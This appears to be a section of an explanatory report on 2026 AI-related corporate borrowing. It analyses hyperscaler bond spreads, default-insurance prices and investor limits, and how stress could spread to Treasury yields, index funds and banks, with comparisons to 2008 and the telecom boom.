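Alphabet's August sale went better than Amazon's in July. Its peak orders were 4.6 times the amount sold, compared with 2.5 times for Amazon, and its concession was only 10 to 15 basis points, according to the August Reuters report carried by CTV News. Alphabet also told investors that it planned to sell bonds in the United States twice a year, which probably helped because buyers dislike surprises. Credit strategists in Baird-Remba (2026), *AI bond deluge tests credit market's appetite*, complained about AI borrowing that companies had signalled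 poorly.

Investors wanted higher yields from SpaceX. By mid-July, the $25 billion of bonds it sold in June traded at yields comparable to those on junk bonds, which are rated below investment grade. The yield on its 30-year bond reached 7.3% by early August, according to Mark (2026), in *Hyperscaler bond yields climb while Nvidia default insurance hits record*. Its shares had fallen 45% from their high, another sign that investors were less sure of the company. They could also expect much more debt. Ma cited a JPMorgan estimate that SpaceX would raise $375 billion from debt between 2026 and 2030, equivalent to an average of three sales a year the size of June's.

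### What JPMorgan thought in August

JPMorgan's analysts made the most complete case that AI borrowers had to pay more to borrow but had no shortage of buyers. According to *Hyperscalers Have $1.7T Debt Capacity for AI*, they wrote that spreads had widened because investors were trying to price in faster borrowing, and that this was "not a reflection of insurers already hitting issuer risk limits". The same report includes their estimate that hyperscalers had room for another $1.7 trillion of debt.

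The report carried several other observations in support:

- The investment-grade market was far less concentrated in a few borrowers than in earlier credit cycles.
- Insurers still had room to buy more hyperscaler debt.
- Securitised data-centre bonds, which pay investors out of pools of rent or similar income, had held up better than AI companies' ordinary bonds.

It also acknowledged that spreads on indices of bonds tied to high-performance computing had widened sharply, and that investors were bargaining harder over price and terms. The analysts expected demand to stay strong while the price kept changing.

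JPMorgan's strategists had already given this explanation in a mid-July note, before the August headlines, and Ma quoted the note's sentence about pricing that month. Technology bonds fell later in July, partly because Alphabet had raised its spending plan. The bank evidently didn't think the fall had changed the explanation.

Matthias Reschke similarly argued on 27 August that the bonds would certainly sell and that only the price was in doubt, 龙 reported. He called the hyperscalers' premium of about 55 basis points substantial and the rise in such premiums a clear signal from the market. He expected more AI bonds to come to Europe and saw borrowing pick up among related companies, such as utilities that power data centres.

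JPMorgan has an interest in this argument because it earns fees from such sales, so it benefits when borrowers believe they can sell more bonds and investors believe they are getting a good price. According to Prime, Reschke said the bank had helped run most of the hyperscalers' deals in European currencies. JPMorgan also helped manage Microsoft's October sale. But the bank also sees investors' orders, and the results of Alphabet's sale three weeks earlier support Reschke's main point.

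### Why estimates of the premium ranged from 9 to 55 basis points

In the same month as Reschke's interview, Karen Choi of the fund manager Capital Group told Reuters that technology spreads were 89 basis points, only nine wider than the whole investment-grade market. Her figure and Reschke's can both be right, because they cover different groups of companies. Choi's includes many technology companies that have borrowed little for AI, and technology companies have traditionally paid some of the lowest spreads of any sector.

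A rough calculation shows whether the figures fit together. Hyperscalers made up 4.8% of the US investment-grade index in August, according to Slok (2026), in *How Diversified Is Your Portfolio, Really?*. Gillum put the whole technology sector at about 10%, so hyperscalers were nearly half of it. If the whole market's spread was 80 basis points and hyperscalers paid 55 more than everyone else, everyone else paid about 77 and hyperscalers about 132:

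4.8% × 132 + 95.2% × 77 ≈ 80

For the technology sector to average 89, its other companies would have to pay about 49, which is low but possible for a group that includes some very safe borrowers. Their figure would not have to be as low if the index Choi used classes Amazon as a retailer, as some bond indices do, because hyperscalers would then make up less of the technology sector.

In October, spreads on AI-related bonds were about 115 basis points, compared with 78 for all US investment-grade bonds, a gap of about 37 basis points, according to Reuters data cited by 정.

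Jeffrey Papai, who trades and sells credit at Goldman Sachs, approached it from the other direction. He removed nine companies from the index: the five hyperscalers, Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD and the server maker Super Micro. The spread on the remaining bonds was 2 to 2.5 basis points lower than the whole index, 龙 reported. The nine companies made up a little over 6% of the index, so their own spreads must have been wider than everyone else's by roughly:

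2.25 ÷ 0.06 ≈ 37 basis points

A year earlier, removing the same companies had raised the spread by about half a basis point. They then made up a little under 4% of the index, so they paid at least 12 basis points less than other companies. The change over the year was therefore about 50 basis points, which is consistent with Papai's estimate in September, also reported by 龙, that AI spreads had widened by more than 50.

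Reschke's figure of 55 is at the high end for August and covers only the five largest borrowers, which sell a lot of long bonds. Long bonds usually have wider spreads than short ones from the same company, so maturity may explain part of any such gap. Choi's figure of 9 understates what AI borrowers paid.

### How portfolio limits restrict buyers

Many investors couldn't keep buying even if they trusted the companies completely. Pension funds and insurers often limit each borrower to 2% or 3% of their assets, Choi said. A $10 billion fund with a 2% limit can hold at most $200 million of one company's bonds. If it already holds $180 million of Amazon's bonds, it can buy only $20 million more, however much extra yield Amazon offers.

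These limits rise only as fast as the fund grows. If the $10 billion fund grows by 5%, its limit for each company rises by $10 million. The fund can also buy more when bonds it holds mature, but few AI bonds mature soon. Papai estimated that only about $45 billion of bonds from hyperscalers and chipmakers would come due in 2027 and 2028, so buyers will have to add nearly all of the new debt to what they already hold.

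Spreads can widen well before every fund reaches its limit. Once the most eager buyers have bought all they want, a company has to attract investors who were less interested at the old price. Managers also tend to stop buying before they reach a formal limit. Choi said that many of her clients would be unhappy to discover that a single bond made up a tenth of their holdings.

JPMorgan was probably right that insurers weren't at their limits in August. Five companies made up 4.8% of the index, an average of about 1% each, well below a 2% limit. But their share had risen from 2.7% in July 2025, and Slok estimated it could approach 10% by 2030. At 10%, they would average 2% each, and a fund with a 2% limit couldn't hold the larger borrowers in proportion to the index. Some investors also count bonds from an SPV such as Beignet as Meta's, which uses up more of their limit on Meta.

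The $1.7 trillion estimate measures this kind of room, not the spread a company would have to pay to use it. The room may also run out sooner than it seemed in August. Goldman forecast in November that hyperscalers would sell $440 billion of bonds in 2027, as 龙 reported. At that rate, they would use up the $1.7 trillion in slightly under four years.

### What a wider spread costs

An extra 50 basis points on $25 billion costs the borrower $125 million a year. That is small compared with Alphabet's planned capital spending of up to $205 billion in 2026, which is more than 1,600 times as much.

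For somebody who already owns long bonds, it is large. If a bond has a duration of 14, typical of a 30-year bond with a coupon of about 6%, its price falls by roughly 14% for each percentage point that its yield rises. The same 50 basis points therefore cut the price by:

14 × 0.5% = 7%

A fund holding $100 million of the bonds immediately loses $7 million on paper. A new 30-year bond from the same company pays its buyer an extra $500,000 a year on $100 million, and those extra payments together are worth about $7 million today, roughly what the existing holder lost.

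Investors were willing to wait because a small widening in spreads could cost them more than the income they gave up by waiting. A bond with a spread of 120 basis points earns 1.2% a year more than a Treasury bond, or about 0.1% a month. If its duration is 14, a widening of nine basis points wipes out a full year of that extra income. An investor who expects another sale with a concession of 15 or 20 basis points does better to give up a few months' spread and buy then.

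Investors earned little extra for the risk of holding ordinary investment-grade bonds in 2026. Those bonds returned just 0.1% more than Treasuries in roughly the first ten months, according to Amanda Lynam of Goldman.

Spreads have risen, but so far not by enough to make companies borrow less. In Chief Investment Officer's *How AI Debt Issuance Is Reshaping the Corporate Bond Market*, John Queen of Capital Group suggested that a company expecting to earn 30% to 50% on its AI investments might not care about 50 or 100 basis points. He thought bonds that looked cheap now would therefore get cheaper. In October the head of investment-grade credit at the fund manager AllianceBernstein also said that higher borrowing costs weren't holding back the financing, 정 reported.

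Investors have asked for better terms as well as more yield. Brill described a preference for faster repayment, finished projects, stronger leases and more collateral. Spreads alone therefore understate how much stricter investors have become with data-centre projects.

### What default insurance cost

A credit default swap, or CDS, pays its buyer if a named borrower defaults. Its price is a yearly fee, quoted in basis points of the amount insured. At 100 basis points, insuring $10 million of debt for five years costs $100,000 a year.

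By the end of July, bond investors had begun to ask a higher price for lending to companies involved in AI. Apollo's *The market is asking questions* (2026), another note by Slok, linked the rise to doubts about whether the spending would pay off quickly enough and how companies were financing it. The price of insurance against an Nvidia default reached a record at about the same time, according to Mark. That was before Nvidia announced its $500 billion financing plan, so the plan can't have caused the record.

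A record price for insuring Nvidia's debt is less significant because the relevant price history is short. Investors had little reason to insure the debt of cash-rich technology companies before the borrowing boom. Papai said clients who had last traded CDS before the 2008 financial crisis were asking for prices again.

| Company | Date in 2026 | Yearly cost of five-year insurance |
|---|---|---|
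| Broadcom | Early October | 136 basis points |
| Meta | Late October | 116 basis points |
| Oracle | Early October | 261 basis points |
| Oracle | Late October | About 275 basis points |
| Oracle | 4 December | 385 basis points |

The late-October prices come from InternetUA's *Microsoft уперше за дев'ять років виходить на ринок облігацій* (2026), which cites Bloomberg.

Traders often use these prices to estimate the chance of default. If lenders would lose 60% of their money in a default, the yearly chance is roughly the price divided by 0.6. For Meta that is 1.16% ÷ 0.6, or about 1.9% a year and 9% over five years. Companies rated as highly as Meta have defaulted far less often than that, so most of the price must reflect something besides expected losses from default. Sellers of insurance want a profit for taking the risk, and some buyers pay more because they need protection. For example,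 a bank that has lent to several Meta projects might buy insurance to reduce its total exposure, even if it doesn't believe Meta is in danger.

Slok argued in mid-September that rising CDS prices reflected the companies' finances. He pointed out that the price of insuring the debt of banks, the largest borrowers in the market, had stayed steady, and concluded that "what the market is repricing is hyperscaler credit fundamentals". This is evidence against a general fear of corporate debt. However, lenders with too much exposure to AI could also have raised hyperscaler CDS prices, without affecting those of banks, by buying more protection. Slok's employer, Apollo, is a large lender to AI projects and earns more on new loans when spreads are wide.

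### Whether supply or credit explains the price

If the volume of bonds caused the wider spreads, spreads should narrow when companies stop selling bonds and widen when sales resume, even for the safest borrowers. If investors doubted the companies' ability to repay, spreads should widen much more for weak borrowers than for strong ones, and bad business news should move prices even without a new sale. Trading from September to December was a reasonable test of the two explanations.

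In September, portfolio managers demanded larger concessions on hyperscalers' bonds mostly because of the volume and unpredictability of the borrowing. They weren't worried about defaults, according to Reuters' *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026). Buyers competed hard for bonds from other industries, and Loren Moran of Wellington Management said that recent deals to finance drug and insurance acquisitions had needed little or no concession. Yet Colby Stilson of Brown Advisory gave a credit concern, as well as the coming supply, as a reason for being selective about hyperscalers: it was difficult to see what return the companies would earn on their investments.

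Papai found that by mid-October there had been no AI bond sale of $3 billion or more since the end of August. Spreads on the whole investment-grade market had moved by just one basis point in two months, although the Federal Reserve had started raising interest rates again. Early in the Fed's previous two rounds of increases, spreads had widened by 27 and 15 basis points. Papai also found good evidence for the supply explanation in a basket of AI credit, whose spreads tended to widen when a wave of sales began and narrow in quiet months such as May and September.

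But the price of insurance against default by Oracle and Broadcom hit records in early October, during the pause. Investors may have been preparing for future borrowing, since Papai counted about $150 billion of upcoming chip financings, some involving Broadcom. They may also have been less confident in the two companies.

The pause ended on 29 October, when Microsoft set out to raise about $25 billion in its first US investment-grade bond sale in more than nine years (Azhar, 2026, *Microsoft expects to raise $25 billion in US bond sale, source says*). Investors ordered more than four times the amount on offer (Söderlund, 2026, *Storslam för Microsoft*). Microsoft has the highest possible rating, AAA, but the first guidance on its 40-year bond was up to 1.35 percentage points over Treasuries, similar to comparable bonds from lower-rated Alphabet and Amazon. If fear of default were driving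 prices, Microsoft should have paid noticeably less. The final spread was probably lower than the guidance, so this is only moderate evidence for the supply explanation.

Four more sales followed within about a week, and hyperscalers raised $67 billion in all. In September, Papai had expected only one more hyperscaler bond before the end of the year. Lynam said the rush came because the five companies together had spent more cash than they generated in the third quarter, and because some were raising money early for 2027.

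These sales took the year's total to $296 billion. Brill's list from the end of November adds up to only $229 billion and includes nothing for Microsoft. The difference equals that week's $67 billion, so his figures evidently stop in late October. Hyperscalers' borrowing therefore paused in the early autumn and then surged, and Microsoft also borrowed.

Investors asked for more extra yield as the supply of AI debt grew. AI borrowers paid an average concession of about 18 basis points in the first days of November, while other companies paid less than 7. The average on AI deals since the start of 2025 was about 8. By 4 November, the spread on the whole US investment-grade market was within four basis points of its March high of 93. It had been around 78 in late October, though the October and November figures may come from different indices. The next day the S&P 500 share index fell 4.4%,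 as investors feared that the winners of the midterm elections would restrict data centres. Lynam thought spreads were more likely to widen than narrow before early December.

Brill wrote on 30 November that investment-grade spreads were in the high 70s of basis points and that the heavy supply of new bonds hadn't affected the broader market. That would mean spreads had narrowed quickly since early November, but his spread figure may be as old as his borrowing figures.

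The cost of insuring Oracle's debt against default rose by 21 basis points on 4 December to a record 385, according to 东方财富网's *甲骨文5年期信用违约互换利差升至历史新高* (2026). The increase followed reports that OpenAI, one of Oracle's most important customers, had missed its fourth-quarter revenue goal by nearly 20%, rather than a new bond sale by Oracle, according to BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*. The yield on Oracle's 2031 bonds reached 8.47%.

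S&P had also downgraded Oracle from the BBB it held in 2025 to BBB-, one notch above junk. Insuring Oracle's debt against default already cost more than the average spread on US junk bonds at its March peak of 335 basis points, so investors were treating the company as riskier than its rating. On the same assumption as for Meta, the price implies a 28% chance of default within five years. Companies rated BBB- have defaulted much less often, so the true chance is probably far lower, but investors were plainly worried about Oracle's ability to pay, not just reluctant to buy more of its bonds.

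JPMorgan's explanation therefore fits Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft well, because their concessions rose and fell mostly with the number of bonds on sale. Their finances can support more debt. Gillum found that hyperscalers' debt after a sale was often only 0.4 to 0.7 times their yearly earnings, compared with nearly three times for the average investment-grade company. Meta probably belongs with them. Insuring its debt against default cost less than half as much as insuring Oracle's, though the cost was not negligible.

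The explanation doesn't hold for Oracle, which has weaker finances and depends heavily on one customer's growth. It could also become less true of the others, because each new bond adds to a company's debt and investors won't know for years whether the data centres it pays for will earn enough.

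## How trouble could spread to other borrowers and lenders

Trouble in AI financing could hurt people who never lent to an AI company. Heavy AI borrowing could raise interest rates for everyone, investors with losses on AI debt could sell other bonds, and banks could get stuck with loans that nobody else wanted to refinance. By December 2026 there was some evidence that AI had helped raise interest rates, but the other two dangers were still mostly conjecture because no hyperscaler had defaulted.

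### Whether AI bonds raised government bond yields

The yield on 30-year US Treasuries reached 5.31% in August 2026, the highest since 2007. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested that AI companies sell fewer long-term bonds and more medium-term ones, according to Patterson and Mallaby in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?* Bessent also announced that the Treasury would buy back some of its long-term bonds and pay for them with short-term debt. Yields then fell a little, though cheaper oil may have been part of the reason.

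Bessent's reasoning is plausible because many fund managers can choose between government and corporate bonds. In August, a Meta bond due in 2066 yielded 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points more than 30-year Treasuries. A manager who moved $10 million from Treasuries to the Meta bond would earn at least $140,000 more a year, and the Treasury would have to find another buyer, perhaps by offering a higher yield.

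Michael Cembalest of JPMorgan estimated that the five hyperscalers and Nvidia had issued about $320 billion of debt by early September, including debt of SPVs they support (Tiarsmith, 2026, *AI Companies' Debt Now Equals 68% of New Long-Term U.S. Treasury Borrowing*). He put the long-term part at $303 billion in ten-year equivalents, which adjust for each bond's sensitivity to changes in yields. For example, if a 30-year bond loses 1.75 times as much as a ten-year bond when yields rise, $10 billion of 30-year bonds counts as $17.5 billion.

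The 68% doesn't mean that AI companies took 68% of the money available for long-term bonds. It implies that the Treasury's new long-term borrowing was about $446 billion:

$303 billion ÷ 0.68 ≈ $446 billion

AI companies therefore accounted for about 40% of the two amounts combined. The 68% figure also depends on how the government borrows. The US budget deficit was almost $2 trillion a year, so the Treasury was probably covering much of it with short-term debt. If the Treasury had borrowed another $200 billion long-term, the figure would have fallen to 47% even with the same borrowing by AI companies. The $303 billion is only about 1% of the nearly $32 trillion of Treasuries that investors already held.

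MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) gives three reasons to expect a limited effect:

- Hyperscalers' spreads had moved closer to those of ordinary companies, so investors were less likely to treat their bonds as a substitute for Treasuries.
- Wider spreads made borrowing more expensive, which could discourage new bonds.
- Banks might be close to the limit of the hyperscaler business they could support. They buy credit default swaps to stay within their limits for each company, and the price of those swaps had risen even more than bond spreads.

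The first argument is reasonable, but a wider spread also gives a Treasury holder more reason to switch. The other two looked weak by early November, when hyperscalers sold $67 billion of bonds in about a week.

MSCI also acknowledged a reason to expect a larger effect, citing research from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas. Banks sell a lot of fixed-rate bonds, but many banks then swap the fixed rate for a floating one, taking back roughly as much long-term interest-rate risk as their bonds added to the market. AI companies prefer to keep paying fixed rates, and may swap floating-rate private loans into fixed-rate ones. A dollar of AI debt can therefore put more pressure on long-term yields than a dollar of bank debt.

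AI investment could raise yields even if the companies sold no bonds. Suppose a company has kept $50 billion of spare cash in Treasuries and now sells them to pay for data centres. Other investors have to buy those Treasuries, much as they would $50 billion of new bonds. Lotfi Karoui of the bond manager Pimco favoured this explanation in a companion note to *The Return of Financial Engineering*. He wrote that AI spending may have contributed to higher real interest rates (rates after inflation), but that there was little evidence that AI bonds were crowding out Treasuries. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, likewise describes investment as a possible cause of higher real rates worldwide. If they are right, Bessent's advice to sell shorter bonds would help only a little.

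Yields also rose for many other reasons. US inflation was above the Federal Reserve's target, and investors expected the Fed to raise rates. The Bank of England attributed most of the rise in British yields to higher expected policy rates, after energy prices rose and growth held up. In France, worries about politics and the government's finances mattered more.

Sebastian Mallaby thought Bessent had the problem backwards and that government deficits were raising interest rates for AI companies. Stanley Druckenmiller, an investor and Bessent's former mentor, also argued that the government should deal with its long-term finances. The government and AI companies draw on the same savings, so borrowing by either can make borrowing more expensive for the other. But the government was borrowing several times as much as AI companies, and AI bonds were probably a minor cause of August's sell-off.

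### What happened to other companies' borrowing costs

If Treasury yields rise by half a percentage point and a company's spread over them stays the same, the company pays an extra $5 million a year on $1 billion of new debt. AI investment that pushes up Treasury yields can therefore make borrowing more expensive for a supermarket chain, even if investors are as willing to lend to it as before.

The evidence that AI borrowing widened other companies' spreads is weak. The Fed's financial stability report of 13 November found that investment-grade spreads had changed little since the spring and spreads on riskier companies' bonds had widened slightly, according to Yicai. Corporate spreads were still below their long-run median. Karoui also saw few signs of wider disruption in corporate credit.

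AI borrowing may even have helped some companies in other industries. Investors that already own as much Amazon or Meta debt as their limits allow have to put new money elsewhere, and in September investors competed hard for bonds from other industries. Companies selling those bonds could pay a narrower spread over Treasuries than they otherwise would, although they still paid more in total if Treasury yields rose.

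AI debt was large enough to affect other borrowers. The Fed found that AI debt's share of US investment-grade bonds from non-financial companies had risen from less than 6% in 2023 to about 31% in 2026. The Bank of England's figure was about 8%, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank compared hyperscalers' bonds with investment-grade bonds worldwide, whereas the Fed included many other AI borrowers and left out banks' bonds.

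### How one company's failure could hurt others

AI companies are also each other's customers. OpenAI has agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing power from Oracle over roughly five years from 2027. Patterson and Mallaby pointed out that this is about $60 billion a year, while OpenAI's annualized revenue in August was about $40 billion.

If OpenAI could pay Oracle only half of what it owed, Oracle would be $30 billion short each year, almost as much as the $32 billion its whole business generated in its 2026 financial year. Oracle would still have to pay rent on the data centres it had leased for OpenAI. If it fell behind, the developers that own the buildings would have trouble repaying their lenders. Oracle might find other customers, but it would be looking just after one of the largest buyers of computing power had cut back.

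Contracts can also stop losses from spreading. CoreWeave usually signs up a customer before it buys chips, so the customer has to keep paying if demand later falls. Amazon or Google could absorb such a loss fairly easily, but the contract protects CoreWeave's lenders much less if the customer is short of money.

The Fed similarly said that large technology companies' guarantees may protect the rest of the financial system by covering the losses of weaker companies, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal. But the large companies may then be much more exposed to a downturn than the debt on their balance sheets suggests, because a guarantee moves a loss to a company better able to pay without making the loss smaller.

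### Who holds the debt

Insurers and investors in Asia buy most hyperscaler bonds, according to Jason Greenblath of the fund manager American Century in Quartz's *The AI boom isn't just a stock market story*. US insurers and pension funds hold about 30% of investment-grade debt in general. If they hold the same share of the $1.1 trillion of public AI debt that the Fed estimated, they own about $330 billion of it.

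Insurers and pension funds could own more than that, because they like long-term bonds and AI companies sell a lot of them. But the $1.1 trillion also includes riskier debt that many of these investors avoid.

Most of these investors don't need to sell when prices fall. They can hold long bonds to maturity and lose money only if the borrower defaults. They could still cause trouble for AI companies by not buying their next bonds.

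The Fed found that high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lending funds held the riskier debt and the shares of AI financing vehicles, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). Life insurers also hold some of the safest AI debt.

Morgan Stanley estimated that AI infrastructure would cost $2.9 trillion between 2025 and 2028, and that private credit would supply $800 billion of it, according to the Bank of England's *All chips in!*. Investors had already asked some private credit funds for their money back, and by April 2026 Blue Owl, Apollo, Blackstone and KKR, which all finance AI projects or plan to, had limited withdrawals from such funds, according to The New Arab's *IMF warns Middle East war driving financial stability risks*.

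Those withdrawals are poor evidence of trouble in AI debt, because one of the main worries behind them was about loans to software companies, which could lose customers to AI. Apollo's Torsten Slok, the podcast's guest, said some software companies will struggle to repay if businesses adopt AI quickly, and data centres may not earn enough if adoption is slow. A fund that lends to both has some protection, because the two are unlikely to do badly for the same reason. But its investors may still try to withdraw their money if they can't tell which loans it holds.

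Limits on withdrawals make a fund less likely to have to sell its loans in a hurry. But they may also lead investors who need cash to sell something else, such as Treasuries or ordinary corporate bonds.

### Why index funds buy more from the biggest borrowers

A bond index fund holds bonds in roughly the same proportions as an index, and most corporate bond indices weight companies by the market value of their debt. A company's weight therefore rises when it borrows more, unlike in a share index, where it rises with the company's share price.

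Take an invented index of $1 trillion in which one company has $10 billion of bonds, or 1%. The company sells another $25 billion while everyone else's debt stays the same. Its new weight is:

($10 billion + $25 billion) ÷ ($1,000 billion + $25 billion) ≈ 3.4%

A $10 billion fund that follows this index now needs about $341 million of the company's bonds instead of $100 million. If no new money comes in, it has to sell $241 million of other companies' bonds, about 2.4% of its holding in each. If the fund is growing, it can buy the company's bonds with new money, but then it has less to spend on other companies' bonds. In both cases, AI borrowing reduces index funds' demand for other companies' bonds.

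Slok calculated in January that if hyperscalers paid for 20% of their planned spending with investment-grade bonds over four years, Amazon would become one of the three largest borrowers in the investment-grade index. Alphabet would rise from 67th to eighth, and Meta, Microsoft and Oracle would also be in the top ten.

Index funds could also spread losses when investors leave. If investors withdraw 5% of the invented fund over worries about its largest AI borrower, the fund has to raise $500 million. It sells its holdings in proportion, which means selling $17 million of that company's bonds and $483 million of other borrowers' bonds. Real funds can soften this effect because they keep some cash and don't hold every bond, but they can't sell only the bonds that worry their investors and still follow the index.

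A downgrade to junk could cause more concentrated selling. S&P rates Oracle one notch above junk, and Mallaby said the company was becoming the largest non-financial borrower in the investment-grade index. If Oracle dropped out of the index, funds that track the index would have to sell its bonds at about the same time, and the junk bond market is much smaller. Index providers usually consider more than one agency's rating, so a downgrade by S&P alone might not remove Oracle from the index.

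People who own these funds may not know that they are lending to AI companies. Dave Friedman, an independent analyst, told Quartz that some of the debt ends up in retirement funds whose savers have "no framework for evaluating it". He was mainly concerned about loans secured by AI chips. A diversified fund is probably a fairly safe way to own ordinary hyperscaler bonds, because if one company's bonds make up 3% of the fund and it defaults, savers lose 3% at most.

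However, AI debt protects savers less than bonds usually do. Many people own bonds partly because they expect them to hold their value when shares fall. Slok noted that the ten largest companies made up 40% of the S&P 500 and that their shares depended heavily on AI. Someone with a share fund and a corporate bond fund could now lose money on both if AI disappoints investors.

### How trouble could reach the banks

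Banks lend to AI projects directly and also lend to the funds that finance them. BIS warned in March 2026 that banks were providing funding lines to the SPVs behind "shadow borrowing". A funding line is a promise to lend up to a certain amount when the borrower asks. In a bad case, the three dangers that BIS listed (refinancing trouble, retreating lenders and calls on guarantees) could follow one after another:

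1. A bank lends an SPV money to build a data centre and expects the SPV to repay it by selling bonds when the building is ready.
2. Investors lose confidence in AI, and private credit funds stop lending.
3. The SPV can't sell its bonds, so the bank has to extend the loan or try to sell the data centre in a weak market.
4. The tenant stops paying, and the lenders call on the company that guaranteed the rent or the building's value.
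5. The guarantor borrows from its own banks to pay, perhaps including the one that lent to the SPV.

The banks end up having lent more to AI than they planned, at a time when they would rather lend less. If they respond by cutting loans to other customers, ordinary businesses with no connection to data centres could lose their credit.

BIS described what could happen but did not estimate how large the funding lines were or how likely such a chain was. The largest deals avoid the refinancing problem. Meta's SPVs sold bonds that last until the late 2040s and repay them gradually, and Anthropic's rent repays Project Big Sky over five years. Most of the hyperscalers' own bonds have maturities of more than five years. The danger is greater for developers and smaller cloud companies that take short-term bank loans and rely on investors to refinance them.

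The Fed has since estimated that the largest US banks had almost $1 trillion of exposure to large technology companies, data-centre developers, SPVs, private credit vehicles and utilities involved in AI finance, EconoTimes reported. Much of that would be safe even in an AI slump, because utilities have other customers and Microsoft doesn't need AI revenue to repay a loan.

Stefan Hepp estimates that credit losses in a severe slump would total $60 billion to $140 billion. If banks bore a third of that, they would lose $20 billion to $47 billion, or 2% to 5% of the exposure the Fed identified. Losses of that size would be painful but wouldn't threaten the banking system, provided they were spread over several large banks.

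Jason Miller of the US bank Citizens told Quartz that when AI deals became very large in late 2025, banks began to reach their internal caps on lending to any one industry. Borrowers then turned to the bond market. The caps limit the banks' risk, but they also help explain why insurers and funds hold so much AI debt.

Other methods of reducing risk may be less effective than they appear. Banks use significant risk transfers, in which investors agree to cover some of the losses on a group of loans for a fee. The amount issued has grown sixfold in ten years, according to Karoui. He warned that the investors are sometimes connected to the same private equity firms that borrow from the banks or sponsor the deals. If such a firm got into trouble, it might fail to repay a bank just when a related investor had to cover the bank's losses. His figures cover all kinds of lending and don't show how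 often this happens in AI deals.

If AI investment pushes up long-term rates, it could also weaken banks that have lent nothing to AI companies, by reducing the value of the bonds they already hold. The Fed noted that banks still had large unrealised losses on fixed-rate assets, which would grow if long-term rates rose.

### What central banks and the IMF concluded

Official concern grew during 2026. In February, Fed staff were more worried about high share prices than about technology companies' debt (Ma, 2026, *Fed staff are more worried about stock prices than tech debt*). By November, the Fed was discussing AI borrowing at much greater length. AI-related debt sales had passed $680 billion by October, about five times the total for all of 2023. The Fed still described the banking system as sound and resilient.

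In a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey included in the Fed's report, 87% of respondents named AI as a leading risk, up from 50% in the spring. The samples were tiny, with about 20 of 23 people naming AI, compared with 10 of 20 in the spring. Respondents were also worried about AI-enabled cyberattacks and a fall in share prices, so the survey is a poor measure of concern about debt alone. They answered in September and October, before Nvidia's leadership crisis and the US midterm elections, and might have been more worried a month later.

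The Bank of England gave the strongest warning, calling AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and saying that stress in one part of the financial system was now more likely to spread to others. It estimated hyperscalers' debts and commitments at just over $4 trillion, including leases, purchase contracts, guarantees and backup facilities, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). Faisal (2026) notes in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* that the Bank counted SpaceX as a hyperscaler and said the figure wasn't an estimate of losses.

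Companies in the Nasdaq Composite share index lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week of November, although prices then partly recovered. Some hedge funds made the fall worse by reducing their borrowing, but the Bank found little effect on other markets. This is the best evidence so far that AI shares can fall a long way without causing a wider panic. It is limited evidence about debt, because the fall was brief and the companies kept paying their lenders.

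The Bank was more worried about a larger shock. Hedge funds borrow to buy both shares and government bonds, and their lenders can demand cash when shares fall. The funds may then have to sell government bonds to raise the cash. Slok said investors using borrowed money in one popular trade held almost 10% of Treasuries. In most slumps, investors buy Treasuries for safety and yields fall. If forced selling were large enough, yields could instead rise during an AI crash, which would make borrowing harder for everyone.

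The International Monetary Fund was less worried in April. It expected trouble in private credit to have a "contained systemic impact" and thought a sharp slowdown in AI investment would have only a modest effect on overall financial stability, though companies that depend on circular financing would suffer more. That assessment may be out of date, because since April AI borrowers have sold several hundred billion dollars of debt, and Nvidia and Broadcom have given most of their guarantees.

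### How AI debt compares with 2008

In 2008, large investment banks had borrowed so much that a small fall in the value of their assets could ruin them. Slok put their leverage at more than 30 times, compared with about 10 for banks today. Business development companies (BDCs), US funds that make private loans, can by law borrow no more than twice their own capital.

| Lender | Leverage | Fall in asset values that would wipe out the owners' money |
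|---|---|---|
| Large investment banks before 2008 | Assets over 30 times capital | About 3% |
| Banks today | Assets about 10 times capital | About 10% |
| BDC at the legal limit | Debt 2 times capital | About 33% |

But this comparison leaves out borrowing by the SPVs themselves. Suppose an SPV buys assets for 100, using 20 from its owners and a loan of 80 from a private credit fund. The fund has borrowed half of that 80 from a bank and has no other loans. If nobody has guaranteed the debt, a forced sale produces these losses:

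| Assets sell for | SPV's owners lose | Fund's investors lose | Bank loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 60 | 20 | 20 | Nothing |
| 30 | 20 | 40 | 10 |

The bank loses money only if the assets lose more than 60% of their value. A guarantee from Meta or Broadcom would further protect the fund and the bank. In 2008, by contrast, many of the mortgage losses fell on banks that had little capital to absorb them.

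Short-term funding made that crisis much worse. Investment banks had to renew many of their loans every day, and collapsed when lenders refused. Slok argued that insurers are safer owners of AI debt because they have promised to pay annuities over 20 or 30 years. This is a good argument about insurers, though some customers can cash in annuities early. It doesn't apply to the hedge funds that use short-term loans to hold Treasuries, and Slok worried more about them than about private credit. As an economist at a large AI lender, he also has an interest in reassuring people.

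Pimco's Karoui made a similar but more cautious case, describing the return of financial engineering as "not 2008, but not nothing". He argued that when spreads are narrow, investors seek higher returns by borrowing more and accepting assets that are complex or hard to sell. Hedge funds' borrowing from their main brokers had roughly doubled since 2022, and bank lending to other financial companies had also grown. He thought most of the examples were small individually but together justified caution. Pimco's large holding of Meta's Louisiana bonds gives it reason both to be optimistic and to study the risks carefully.

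### How AI debt compares with the telecom boom

The telecom boom of about 2000 is a closer comparison, because companies then also built expensive networks before they had enough customers. According to Slok, spending on fibre-optic cables rose from about 0.5% of US GDP to 1.2% over several years, and a mild recession followed in 2001. He put data-centre construction at about 1% of GDP in 2026 and expected it to peak at around 3%.

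His measure of AI spending must be fairly narrow, because the five hyperscalers' expected capital expenditure of $777 billion would alone be more than 2% of US GDP, although they spend some of it abroad. By either measure, the rise is larger than in the fibre boom, and the Fed thought the pace of investment might soon exceed that of the 1990s.

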